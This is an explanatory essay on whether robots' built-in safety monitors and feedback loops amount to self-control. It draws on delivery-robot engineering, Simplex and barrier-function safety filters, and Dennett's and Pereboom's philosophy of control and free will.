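# Self-control in robots: internal control systems, autonomy, free will and the objection from design

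## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Many robots monitor their own behaviour, predict where it will lead and correct it before a person has to step in. Engineers sometimes call this self-control. In its much older use, the word describes people sticking to their better judgement when they want to do something else. Philosophers connect this capacity to autonomy, free will and blame. It is an open question whether the word refers to the same thing in both cases or to two things that are only similar. The question has some practical importance now that robots share pavements with the public.

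A delivery robot is taking a meal down a city street. Its route planner has chosen a path and is requesting full speed along it. A child steps out of a doorway just ahead. The planner keeps requesting full speed, but the robot slows down because a safety monitor between the planner and the wheels overrides the request.

Commercial robots behave roughly like this, at least by their makers' accounts. The delivery company Starship states that its robot slows when an object is beside it and stops when one is in front. *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026), by the head of safety at rival firm Serve Robotics, describes learned models working inside rule-based guardrails, with slower travel near blind corners and in crowds. Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor*, a tutorial for a robot-navigation software package, is a better guide to the mechanism. Engineers draw two boxes on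 the ground in front of the robot. In the tutorial's example, the outer box reaches 0.6 metres forward and the inner one 0.4 metres. A laser scanner registers a point wherever its beam strikes something. Four or more points in the outer box cut the robot's speed to 30 per cent of the requested value, and four or more in the inner box stop it. Nav2's *Collision Monitor* explains that the monitor takes its data straight from the sensors, bypassing the trajectory planners. It has to be the last step before the velocity command goes out. The monitor does not distinguish a child from a litter bin, because it registers both only as points in a box.

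More elaborate monitors look ahead. In the Simplex architecture, described in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), a capable but unproven program drives the machine, a simple, trusted one serves as a backup, and a monitor switches between them. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), applied this design to a robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path on a two-metre pavement. They deliberately cut short the driving program's training to make it unsafe. On a simulated square track, the robot strayed up to 2.75 metres from the path with that program alone, and at most 0.94 metres with the monitor.

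A follow-up on a physical robot shows more clearly who is doing the controlling. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, injected faults into the driving program and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted. At every step, the monitor checks whether a trusted program could still bring the robot back after the proposed action. If not, the trusted program takes over until the robot is safely near its path again. With a prediction of one step, a twentieth of a second, every configuration broke the one-metre limit. With fifteen steps, or three quarters of a second, the robot never strayed as far as 0.7 metres. The robot made each correction with no one at the controls, but people chose how far ahead the monitor predicted after seeing what happened when it did not predict far enough.

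Did the robot control itself when it slowed for the child, or did its engineers control it in advance? Both descriptions fit the event. There would be no puzzle if a remote supervisor had pressed a brake button, and both Starship and Serve do keep people watching their robots. Part of the difficulty is that the word "control" covers several questions. Does the robot have control at all, or do forces just push it around, as gravity pulls a ball to the bottom of a bowl? If it has control, is that control its own, or does it belong to its engineers? And is it the kind of control that people have? Answering yes to one question doesn't mean the answer to the next is yes. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, in some sense, but the householder picks the temperature. A dog that stops at the kerb is surely moving its own legs, but hardly anyone would hold it to the standards of an adult.

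### Terms from engineering and from philosophy

A controller is the part of a system that compares how things are with how they should be and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat, the standard example, compares the room's temperature with the setting and switches the heating on or off. In the delivery robot, the program that measures the robot's distance from the planned path and steers it back is also a controller.

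In a feedback loop, the measured results of an action shape the next action. The heating warms the room, the warmth changes the thermostat's reading, and the new reading turns the heating off. Steering works the same way, since each turn of the wheels changes the distance the robot measures next. A timer that runs the heating for an hour, whatever the temperature, has no such loop.

A machine self-regulates when it monitors and corrects its own behaviour through internal loops. The slowing robot and the robot that hands control over to its trusted program are both examples.

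Self-control, by contrast, is the human capacity to hold to one's better judgement against a contrary desire. For example, a human bicycle courier who is late and paid by the delivery sees the same child. She badly wants to keep her speed, but she judges that she ought to brake, and does. *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) follows Aristotle in treating self-control as the contrary of akrasia, or weakness of will, which is acting against what one judges best at the time. The courier would show weakness of will if she rode on despite her judgement.

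Free will is harder to define without taking sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) treats the term as the standard name for a significant kind of control over one's actions, and leaves open what that control requires. A workable definition is the capacity to choose between alternatives and control the resulting action, in whatever sense moral responsibility requires. A person is morally responsible for an act when others may fairly praise or blame them for it. List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024) distinguishes, as judges do, someone who commits a premeditated crime with their faculties intact from a sleepwalker who causes harm by accident.

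Determinism is the thesis that, given how things stand at one time, the laws of nature fix everything that happens afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* starts from a similar definition. If determinism is true, the state of the world a century before the courier's birth already settled that she would brake. The encyclopedia distinguishes two worries about this, that she could not have done otherwise and that she is not the ultimate source of what she did.

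Three positions respond to that worry:

- Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. For a compatibilist, the courier may brake freely although earlier events fixed that she would, provided that the braking comes from her own judgement in the right way. List cites a survey of professional philosophers in which almost 60 per cent described themselves as compatibilists.
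- Libertarianism about free will (no relation to the political doctrine) is the view that people do have free will and that determinism would rule it out, so determinism must be false. On this view the courier braked freely only if, with everything before that moment exactly as it was, she could still have ridden on.
- Free-will scepticism is the view that people lack free will. The courier's braking is then no more up to her, in the sense that matters, than a knee-jerk. Many sceptics get there from determinism, but PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, notes that some think undetermined choices no better, because they would be too much a matter of chance.

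### Kind and degree

Two things differ in degree when one has more of something than the other. A monitor that predicts fifteen steps ahead differs in degree from one that predicts a single step, even though the difference determines whether the robot stays on the pavement. Two things differ in kind when no further amount of the same capacities would remove the difference. A forged banknote differs in kind from a real one. Even if the forger improves the paper and ink until no instrument can distinguish the two, the note is still a forgery, because whether a banknote is genuine depends on who issued it.

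The gap between a thermostat and a courier is enormous, but even an enormous gap might be one of degree. Two things may also differ in kind in one respect and only in degree in another, so saying that robots and people differ in kind is not much use without saying in what respect.

Hakli and Mäkelä describe a pattern in arguments about robot responsibility. A critic names a capacity that responsible agents need and robots lack, and roboticists reply that they can build it into the next generation. This reply works only if the difference is one of degree, so that robots could gain the capacity through more of what they already have, and not if it is a difference in kind that no amount of that would close.

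A robot's built-in control might differ in kind from human self-control in how it works, whether there is an inner conflict to master, what purposes it serves, and whether it was designed.

The monitor in the Nav2 example works by counting points and multiplying a speed by 0.3, whereas the courier recognises a child and knows that a bicycle could injure one. But she also senses, compares and corrects, and her knowledge may consist only of many more such loops using better information. The difference between silicon and nerve cells matters little unless it changes what the system can do.

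The robot may not have inner conflict of the kind the courier has. When the planner requests full speed, the monitor cuts it, much as the courier's judgement overrules her hurry. But the monitor comes last in the chain of control, so the planner's request cannot take effect while the monitor works and detects the obstacle, whereas the courier's hurry sometimes prevails. Two programs with incompatible outputs also may not amount to one agent in conflict with itself. Hakli and Mäkelä raise the possibility of a weak-willed robot and add that designing one may not be in anyone's interest.

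Another question is whose purposes the control serves. Streeter reports that Serve set its robot's braking at about half the acceleration of gravity, to match the way other users of the street slow down, so that it stops with the urgency people are used to. That choice serves pedestrians and no doubt the company, but it is much less clear that it serves the robot, or that anything could. The courier also works for somebody else's ends, but she has some of her own and can resign. Calling the robot "autonomous" does not settle the question, because in everyday speech the word can mean either running without an operator or governing oneself.

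The robot's origin in design gives the banknote comparison its force. Engineers set the size of the boxes before the robot met a child, and they could have set everything else about it too. Nobody designed the courier's character in that way, though she did not choose her genes or upbringing either. Whether being designed takes away control that the same system would otherwise have is a separate question, which philosophers have debated using imaginary designed people as well as robots.

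### Who may be blamed

Legislatures have already passed laws on delivery robots without an answer to this question. The Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator* treats the business that runs a delivery robot as its operator for assessing compliance with traffic law, and requires that a human agent be able to monitor the robot or take physical control of it. In 2021 the Iowa Legislature provided that injury claims arising from such a robot follow the law for claims arising from pedestrians' conduct. Companies also answer for their robots in practice. In March 2026 two delivery robots smashed glass bus shelters in Chicago within a week, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. Serve, which ran one of them, said it was reviewing the incident, and Coco Robotics, which ran the other, opened an internal investigation.

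Rules of this sort determine who pays or who answers to the authorities, but not who deserves blame. That depends partly on whether built-in control differs from human self-control in kind or only in degree. If it differs only in degree, a good enough robot might one day be a fair target of blame, perhaps alongside the people who made it. If it differs in kind, and in a respect on which blame depends, no improvement of the same sort will make the robot a fair target, and when it fails to slow for a child, the blame must fall on people or on nobody. A difference in kind that has no bearing on blame would not settle the question. Showing that robots can have free will would not be enough either, because List holds that moral responsibility requires both free will and a capacity for moral thought.

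The robot and the courier could also turn out to be equal because neither is truly morally responsible. In *Free will*, Strawson (2011) discusses an argument that nothing can be, which he finds very strong, though he accepts that it leaves most people still convinced of their own responsibility. If the argument is sound, the courier is no more responsible in this sense than the robot, and any difference between them that matters for blame has to lie in a less demanding kind of control.

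## The difference between controlling something and causing it

The delivery robot's engineers helped cause it to slow for the child, since they programmed the monitor and sized its boxes. If the philosopher Daniel Dennett is right that causing and controlling are different relations, this doesn't settle whether they also controlled the slowing. He developed the idea in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book on free will with a chapter on control and self-control, and returned to it in an Amherst lecture, *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), and later in *Herding Cats and Free Will Inflation*. The distinction matters a great deal to his account of free will. Brincker (2015), in *Evolution Beyond Determinism*, summarizes free will on his view as an evolved ability to anticipate outcomes and to control things flexibly in line with one's preferences and deliberations.

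Someone who fires a rifle causes the bullet's flight. She chooses the moment and the direction, but she cannot control the bullet after it leaves the barrel, so it misses if the target steps aside. Launching a guided missile also causes its flight, but during the flight a controller receives information about the missile's position and sends corrections to its fins, so when the target turns, the missile turns too. The controller may be a person at a console or a computer on board. Either way, information travels to and from the controller, whereas the shooter has no such exchange with the bullet. Dennett uses ballistic trajectories and remote control to make the same contrast.

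In *Elbow Room*, Daniel Dennett proposed that A controls B when A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. To do this, A needs a preferred state for B, information about B's present state, and the power to change it. A bus passenger has a preferred destination and can see where the bus is, but she cannot steer. A blindfolded driver has a preference and can steer, but lacks information about where the car is. A branch that falls on the accelerator can change the car's speed, but has neither a preference nor information. "Wants" need not refer to anything mental here, since a thermostat's dial setting serves as its preference.

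Control does not require determinism to be false. Dennett credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with the remark that nobody has ever concluded from determinism that thermostats do not control temperature. If determinism is true, the distant past fixed every click of the thermostat, but the room still stays at 20 degrees through a cold night because the thermostat is there. Dennett (2017) adds in *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom* that control is easier in a deterministic setting than in one where random events keep interfering. Control also does not require the power to counteract everything. A heating system that fails in a once-a-century freeze still controls the temperature in an ordinary winter.

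If the past allows only one outcome at each moment, in what sense can the thermostat bring the room to any of several temperatures? In *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* (2017), Dennett answers with the example of a car travelling at 60 miles an hour. It can also do 80, but not in precisely the same conditions, because the driver has to press harder on the accelerator. People test an ability by varying the conditions and seeing what happens, and they would learn nothing about it by replaying one moment exactly. By that test, a fully deterministic thermostat can hold a room at 18 degrees or at 22. This seems to be the sense of "can" that control needs, though whether it is also the sense that moral responsibility needs is more contentious.

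### How many responses a controller needs

A drone can move in three dimensions and can also yaw, pitch and roll. Engineers call each independent way a system can vary a degree of freedom. For Dennett, each one is an opportunity for control, or a need for it. The pilot's handset must have a knob, button or joystick for every degree of freedom she is to control, and any others are out of control. In an interview with Tufts Now (2020), he makes the same point about the joints of a robot arm. He adds that a person has millions of degrees of freedom, because people can vary what they think about next as well as where they put their arms.

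The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had stated a related idea exactly in the 1950s, as the law of requisite variety. Variety here means the number of distinct states something can be in. To hold a result steady, a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as the disturbances require.

Suppose that a sloping pavement pushes a delivery robot to the right by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 centimetres for every metre it travels, depending on the slope, and that the robot steers left to compensate. With six steering settings, one for each push, it can cancel them all and hold its line. With only three settings, of 1, 3 and 5 centimetres, it cancels the pushes of 1, 3 and 5, but the other pushes leave it drifting by a centimetre per metre. There are now two possible results where there was one, and no better choice of three settings would get rid of the second. Six pushes have to share three settings,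 so at least one setting must serve for two different pushes, and the same steering against different pushes leaves different drifts. In general, wherever different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the response stays the same:

number of distinct outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

In the example, 6 ÷ 3 = 2. Bringing the outcomes down to one takes six responses.

A controller also needs the information to choose between its responses. If the robot's sensor cannot distinguish a push of 1 centimetre from a push of 2, the robot must steer the same way against both, and at least one of them will carry it off its line however many settings it has. The monitor that slowed for the child can only leave the requested speed alone, reduce it or stop the robot.

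### Handing over control on Mars

A team on Earth driving a Mars rover by joystick would have a preferred route, pictures from the rover's cameras and a radio to send commands. But a radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between the planets, depending on their positions in their orbits. Suppose it takes ten minutes, and the rover is rolling at 4 centimetres a second towards a drop 5 metres ahead. The rover reaches the edge in about two minutes. The picture showing the edge reaches Earth eight minutes later, and even an instant command to stop takes another ten minutes to get back. The team has information about the rover and power over it, but both come too late to stop it at the edge.

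It could let the rover move only in short hops and wait for a picture after each one, which is safe but very slow. To go faster, the makers have to put the loop on board, so that the rover detects the edge and brakes without waiting for a command. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, saw this early. In *Computer Control of a Machine for Exploring Mars* (1964), he discussed a proposal to land a 5,000-pound package that would spend a year looking for life, and argued that the package should be mobile and carry its own programmable computer, with "sense and motor organs".

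In practice, spacecraft gained autonomy more slowly. According to the summary of *The Autonomous Viking* (Hutchings, 1983), the two Viking spacecraft were launched to Mars in 1975 for 90 days of intense observation but stayed in use until 1980. Delays in controlling the orbiters from Earth grew during the last three phases of the mission. As late as 1999, most spacecraft still followed detailed low-level commands from the ground, according to MIT Technology Review (1999). When their computers detected a problem with a key system, they shut down nonessential systems and waited for instructions. In May of that year, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory gave onboard software control of its Deep Space 1 probe for 35 hours.

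The makers usually keep some control after a handover of this kind. Suppose the rover's team lets it steer itself but keeps an override, a command that stops the rover or changes its route. The rover now makes the corrections that a person would have made under remote control, and the team controls only what it can still affect after the signal delay. It can decide where the rover goes tomorrow, or whether it goes on at all, but not whether it brakes at this edge. An override matters even if nobody uses it, because a team that sees trouble coming and could stop the rover, but doesn't, has decided to let it continue. On a city street, where signals take a fraction of a second, a human supervisor with an override could control much more of what a robot does, provided that she is watching and reacts in time.

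Now suppose the rover's antenna fails for good. The team's past choices still help to cause every turn the rover makes, since the team decided how steep a slope counts as dangerous and how hard to brake. But the engineers can no longer receive reports from the rover or send it commands, so they can't control it any more than the shooter can control the bullet after firing. Unlike the bullet, the rover still corrects its own course. Dennett asks his readers to think of themselves in much the same way, as drones with onboard rather than remote control, autonomous in the sense that no other agent is controlling them.

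### A puppet, a hidden controller and a thermostat

A puppeteer sees where the puppet's arm is, wants it somewhere else and pulls a string. The puppet has no preferred position and corrects nothing, so all the control is the puppeteer's. The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris, who rejects free will, has said that a puppet is free as long as it loves its strings. Dennett accepts the line but adds that people who love their strings, meaning the causes that move them, will protect those strings from anyone who might get hold of them. To do that, he says, they need to keep some of their thinking private.

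A case is harder to judge when the person being controlled never notices the controller. Pereboom (2017), in *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, imagines a man called Plum whose brain a team of neuroscientists can alter at any time by something like radio. Just before Plum starts to reason about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly self-interested, knowing that he will then decide to kill a man called White, which he would not otherwise have done. But Plum feels no irresistible urge. He often reasons selfishly anyway, and he would have held back if his reasons had been different in certain ways. Pereboom thinks that Plum does not deserve blame, but acknowledges that some philosophers disagree.

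On Dennett's account, the neuroscientists control Plum because they have a preferred outcome, know enough about his brain, and can change it when they like. Plum doesn't know about them, but Dennett's conditions for control don't concern what the controlled party knows. Dennett also lists freedom from control by another agent among the six features of a morally competent agent, and he thinks all six come in degrees. Plum's case seems to fit this, since he still weighs reasons and moves his own limbs, just as a delivery robot would still steer round lampposts if a hacker had secretly changed its destination.

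The thermostat passes the test, which may suggest that the test is too easy. The householder also controls the temperature, by choosing the setting, but the thermostat still does the regulating. Dennett accepts that such simple systems have control. In the abstracts for his *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, he calls autonomy self-control and says that bacteria, oak trees and ants have a simple form of it, which needs no consciousness unless we are willing to call automatic lifts conscious. This seems right, but only as a claim about control. The delivery robot has control and the rover had it too, but this does little to show that either could be blamed. A thermostat regulates one quantity with two responses and cannot change its own setting, whereas the human courier can reconsider whether arriving on time is worth the risk.

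### Borrowed control

The rover with the dead antenna brakes at the edge by its own loop, with nobody else involved. But the engineers made staying upright its preferred state, and they supplied everything it controls with, including the sensors, the rule and the brakes. One could fairly say that its control is borrowed from them, and that "its own loop" only describes where the hardware is.

The same complaint applies to people. Dixon (1985), in *Compatibilism Without Utilitarianism*, attributes it to the hard determinist, a free-will sceptic who argues from determinism that even our ability to control our desires ultimately comes from genes and surroundings we did not control. Dixon does not accept this conclusion. He thinks that attributing every action to luck misuses the concept and ignores the role of skill. Biology offers a different reason to doubt that the thing that moves is what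 controls the movement. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) discusses a field theory on which goal-directed behaviour arises when things at a higher level of organisation influence the things nested within them. A dung beetle holds its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand, but on such a theory this persistence alone would not show that the guidance starts in the beetle.

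Dennett replies that no controller can control all of its own controls. If real control required having controlled the source of that control, nothing would ever have controlled anything. The engineers did not choose their own genes or schooling, so they would have no control of their own for the rover to borrow. He regards this as close to a refutation of the requirement, since control engineers routinely study control and can distinguish a system that controls itself from one that another agent controls.

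He also denies that the past is a controller. In an exchange with the philosopher Gregg Caruso, quoted in Philosophics' *Moral Responsibility* (2022), he argues that your past could control you only if it could monitor feedback about your behaviour and adjust its interventions, which he calls nonsense. He thinks a normal past instead made you able to control yourself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps his case by noting that a world can run on deterministic laws without anyone having intentionally set its starting conditions. In such a world, a long chain of causes leads to the courier's braking, but no one started it because they wanted her to brake.

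This argument works well against the idea that the past is a sort of remote operator. It is weaker against Pereboom, who agrees that people would shape and control their actions in robust ways even if determinism were true. He denies that this control would be enough for anyone to deserve blame simply for having done wrong. Since nobody thinks a thermostat deserves anything, the thermostat example doesn't address his point.

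The answer is weakest when the designer foresees everything. Suppose an engineer can work out in advance every rock, dust storm and slipping wheel that a rover will meet. She wants it at a certain crater at noon on its fortieth day. She searches possible designs for one that will end up there, builds it, launches it and has no further contact with it. She gets no feedback, so by that test she controls the rover no more than the past controls the courier. Yet she could have put it in whichever state she wanted, which is what *Elbow Room* required of a controller. The two ways of stating the account give different results here because feedback supplies information a controller lacks, and she already has all the information she needs.

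In less extreme and more familiar cases, a skilled shooter who fires at a fixed target ten metres away controls, in an ordinary sense, where the bullet goes, and so does an engineer who programs a caged factory arm to repeat one weld. Even Plum's neuroscientists need not watch him once they have pressed the button, since they know what he will do. Foresight can evidently replace some feedback, and it can replace more when the surroundings are more predictable.

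Dennett partly concedes this. He writes that if he were playing rock, paper, scissors for high stakes against an all-knowing and all-powerful opponent, he would want determinism to be false. He also says that all the chance events that will ever tip your decisions might as well be in your brain from birth, as long as nobody can discover them in advance. Your safety from control then depends on nobody being able to foresee what you will do, as well as on the fact that the past cannot watch you. Dennett considers the all-knowing opponent too unlikely to worry about, which is reasonable for real robots. Engineers had to run a pavement robot to find out how far ahead its monitor should predict, and no one can list all the rocks on Mars.

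But an unlikely designer is still a counterexample to the claim that control always needs feedback, and philosophers have used such designers to argue against compatibilism. It doesn't follow that the rover under such a designer controls nothing. Her plan depends on the rover braking at every edge along the way, and without the feedback loop that does this, it would never have reached the crater.

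## Feedback loops that regulate a robot's behaviour

The simplest loop that could keep the delivery robot on its heading has one measurement, one response and one number for the engineers to choose. Several times a second, the robot measures its heading error, which is the angle between the way it points and the way it should point. It then turns back by K times that error. An error of e therefore becomes

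e − K·e = (1 − K)·e

Suppose the robot starts 8 degrees off course, and each correction turns it back by K times the error. If K is 0.5, each correction removes half the error, so it falls to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. If K is 1.5, the robot turns too far each time, but the error still shrinks, to −4, 2 and −1, where a minus sign means that the robot points off to the other side. If K is 2.5, the error goes to −12 degrees, then 18, then −27. The robot measures the error correctly and turns in the right direction every time, but it turns so far that each correction makes the error larger.

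The error shrinks to zero only if K is between 0 and 2. If K is exactly 2, the error alternates between 8 and −8 degrees forever. If K is negative, the robot turns further away from its heading, as it would if its steering were connected backwards.

Outdated measurements can also prevent a loop from settling. With K at 1, a robot using a fresh measurement removes the whole error in one step. If each correction uses the measurement from one step earlier, the error runs 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8, 8 and keeps oscillating.

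The engineers don't have full control of K. It is the product of the gain (the turn the program commands for each degree of error) and the response (how far the robot actually turns for each degree commanded). With a gain of 0.5 and a response of 1, K is 0.5. If a mechanic fits motors that turn the robot five times as far for the same command, K becomes 2.5 without any change to the program. The loop can change the robot's direction, but not its own gain or the heading it aims for, so with K at 2.5 it will keep increasing the error until someone intervenes.

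### A loop that adjusts another loop

In 1948 W. Ross Ashby completed the homeostat, a machine that could correct this kind of problem by itself. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the centre, and these currents turned the other units' magnets. Depending on the direction and strength of the connections, the magnets either settled at the centre or swung further and further from it.

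A second loop changed the connections. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and a stepping switch moved from one position to the next until the magnet came back. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, which gave 390,625 combinations, and Ashby took the values for the positions from a published table of random numbers. He called such a system ultrastable. Di Paolo (2006) describes the second loop as secondary feedback because it acts on the settings of the first.

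Ashby tested a single unit of the homeostat by reversing its connection, which made it unstable. The first new setting happened to work. After another reversal, the switch went through three unstable settings before reaching a stable one. In a different test, he joined two magnets with a glass fibre, forcing them to move together, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place, and became unstable when he removed it.

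Ashby compared an ultrastable system with an aeroplane's automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the wing controls the wrong way round, it will roll the aeroplane further and further over. An ultrastable autopilot would make the same mistake at first, but once the roll passed a limit, it would start changing its own connections at random. The limit has to come well before the point of real harm because the search takes time. If one setting in ten works, it takes ten tries on average, and the aeroplane may not have time for that many.

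Modern adaptive control usually estimates the robot's response instead of searching blindly. The robot with the new motors commands a turn of 4 degrees, measures a turn of 20, and calculates that its response is now 5. To bring K back to 0.5, it cuts its gain to 0.1. The robot needs only one bad correction to correct its gain, but the estimate can also mislead. On ice, a robot with the original motors might command 4 degrees, turn only 1, and raise its gain from 0.5 to 2. When it returns to dry pavement, K is 2, and the robot swings from side to side until it corrects its estimate. Engineers therefore usually limit how far and how fast the gain can change.

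Neither machine can change what counts as success. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* describes the values that the machine must keep within limits as its goal or ideal, and the machine's changes are adaptive only relative to those values. Ashby chose the 45-degree limit and the list of possible settings, but not the setting on which the machine came to rest, which he could have learned only by looking at the switches.

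He also thought that the machine resolved an old dispute about whether something fully determined can change spontaneously. An observer who sees only the magnets will see the behaviour change abruptly for no visible reason, but one who also sees the switches will find that each state follows from the one before.

### Layers that suppress one another

According to Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), most researchers in the mid-1980s thought that a mobile robot needed a sensing system, a planning system and an execution system. Information passed from each system to the next, so the robot could not run until all three existed. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), Rodney Brooks divided the work by behaviour instead.

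Brooks's bottom layer only keeps the robot from touching things. It treats every obstacle that the sonar detects as a force that pushes the robot away and weakens with the square of the distance, and it moves the robot when the total push is large enough. A separate module halts the robot if something is directly ahead. Brooks debugged this layer thoroughly and then left it alone. A second layer picks a new direction every ten seconds or so, adjusts it to avoid obstacles and sends the result to the wheels. A third looks for open space in the distance and steers the robot towards it.

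A higher layer can suppress a lower one by replacing its messages for a preset time. If the higher layer stops sending, the lower layer's commands get through again once that time runs out. The lower layer keeps running throughout and receives no information about the layers above it. This arrangement is nearly the reverse of the delivery robot's, in which the safety monitor can override the planner but the planner cannot override the monitor. However, the emergency halt in Brooks's robot still works whatever the higher layers send.

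The robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without hitting anything, though Brooks admits that the people moving around it took care to move slowly. He also found that with only the bottom layer running, two people could herd it almost anywhere, including through doors and between rows of disk drives. They controlled it by Dennett's test, because they had a place in mind, could see where the robot was and could make it move. They could steer it because it was constantly regulating its own distance from them, so a robot's own feedback loop evidently does little to protect it from control by others.

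Sometimes a sonar error led the third layer to pick a goal behind a wall. The robot then stopped where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall roughly cancelled. After a few seconds another module detected that the robot was idle and started a new search for open space. No part of the robot weighed the goal against the wall, since the design has no central control. The messages that get through change from moment to moment, but Brooks fixed the modules, the wiring between them and the length of each suppression.

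### Monitor, analyse, plan, execute

In 2001 IBM warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to manage, and it turned to self-regulation as a solution. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), by IBM's Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess, proposes attaching a software manager to each component, such as a server or a database. The manager monitors the component and its surroundings, analyses the data, plans a change and executes it, drawing on a shared store of knowledge at each step.

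The same cycle would work for managing a delivery robot's battery. The manager detects that the robot is using 6 per cent of its charge per kilometre instead of the expected 4. It calculates that the remaining 5 kilometres will take 30 per cent, but only 25 per cent is left. It plans a flatter route, or a stop at a charger, and sends the new route to the navigation program. It also stores the 6 per cent figure for next time.

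Kephart and Chess imagine managers that can replace parts of a program as well as adjust numbers. In their example, an accounting system installs an upgrade with five new modules. Minutes later, tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. Another manager infers from the dependencies between modules which one caused the fault and sends a report to a human developer, who repairs the module.

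In this scheme, a manager's goals come from its designer, from other managers with authority over it, or from agreements with its peers. It can refuse a request that does not fit these goals. But people still have to supply the policies that guide the whole system. Kephart and Chess expect self-management to reduce human errors but greatly magnify the effects of any mistake in the goals. For example, if a company told its robots to maximise deliveries per battery charge, they might turn down every customer at the top of a hill.

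The article proposes that systems check the goals they receive for inconsistency and danger. If that fails, they should rely on "deep-seated notions of what constitutes acceptable behavior", which, like the goals, somebody would have to supply.

### A trusted program in reserve

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* traces the Simplex arrangement, with its monitor and trusted backup program, to the problem of testing complex new controllers on equipment where a failure could be dangerous. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with the task of sorting a list. Engineers have a slow program they have proved correct and a fast one they can't. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not alter them, give it a time limit, and check that the result is in order. If the result is late or wrong,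 the slow program sorts the list, so the final list is correct even if the fast program always fails.

This works because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one. With a moving machine, there may be no way to check whether a steering command is the right one, so the monitor applies the easier test of whether the machine would still be stable after the command. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others. He cites the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated flight-control software and a secondary controller based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. While the newer software flies the aircraft, it should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

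The untrusted part can also be a person. Sha describes a hospital pump that gives a patient more painkiller when she presses a button. Nobody can verify how she will behave, and an overdose can kill her, so the pump has to be safe whatever she does.

The capable program's freedom depends on how well engineers know the limits of the trusted one. If they underestimate the range of conditions from which the trusted program can recover, it takes over too early and the robot performs worse than it could. If they overestimate the range, it may take over too late. Jäger and colleagues certified many small parts of this range in advance, and their path-following robot combined the parts that fitted its situation as it drove. The monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

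Averaging the two programs' commands would avoid the abrupt handover, but it can be dangerous. If one program steers left around a lamppost and the other steers right, the averaged command sends the robot straight into it.

A change in the machine itself is harder to handle. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that a physical failure can alter how a machine responds, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. For example, a trusted program that engineers tested on a robot with four working wheels may be useless after one wheel fails. Their version adds a monitor for this uncertainty and a reserve controller that tolerates faults, which gives the safety program some of the benefits of adaptive control.

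### Control barrier functions

Whereas Simplex replaces the capable program's command altogether, a filter based on a control barrier function changes the command only as much as safety requires. The designers choose a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter rules out any command that would make h fall faster than a·h, where a is a constant, so the closer the robot gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach.

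For a robot driving straight at a lamppost, h can be the distance d minus a minimum distance d_min. It falls at the robot's speed v, so the rule becomes

v ≤ a·(d − d_min)

If a is 0.5 per second and d_min is 1 metre, the limit is 1.0 metre per second when the lamppost is 3 metres away, 0.2 when it is 1.4 metres away, and zero at 1 metre. If the planner requests 1.5 metres per second at 3 metres, the filter sends 1.0, the nearest speed the rule allows. At the same distance, the filter passes on a request for 0.6 unchanged. A robot travelling at the limit halves its distance from the one-metre line every 1.4 seconds and never crosses it.

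This guarantee applies to a robot that updates its speed continuously. If the robot updates once every T seconds, each step multiplies the remaining gap by (1 − a·T), which is the formula for the heading error with a·T in place of K. At twenty updates a second, a·T is 0.025 and the gap shrinks smoothly. At one update every three seconds, a·T is 1.5. A robot that starts 3 metres from the lamppost then drives at 1.0 metre per second for three seconds and hits it.

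The rule becomes stricter when a person is moving towards the robot. If a child runs at it at 2 metres per second, the robot's speed limit drops by 2 metres per second. At a distance of 3 metres the limit is −1.0, so the robot has to back away at 1 metre per second or faster. If a wall blocks its retreat, no command satisfies the rule. Jäger and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of such filters, along with rapid switching near the safety limit, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors.

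In the hardware experiment in *VertexCBF* (2026), one or two pedestrians deliberately walked into a mobile robot's path in each of ten trials. The planner had no safety rules of its own, and the filter used a barrier function that a neural network had learned. The robot avoided a collision every time, but the value of h fell slightly below zero as people passed, which the rule is meant to prevent. These dips did not lead to contact because the designers had made the robot and the pedestrians a few centimetres larger in training than they really were. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, lists possible causes of the dips, including wheels slipping in turns, late or noisy sensor data, and commands that stay fixed between updates. Ten trials is also a small sample, since a robot that hit someone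 in one crossing out of five would still get through ten crossings safely about one time in nine.

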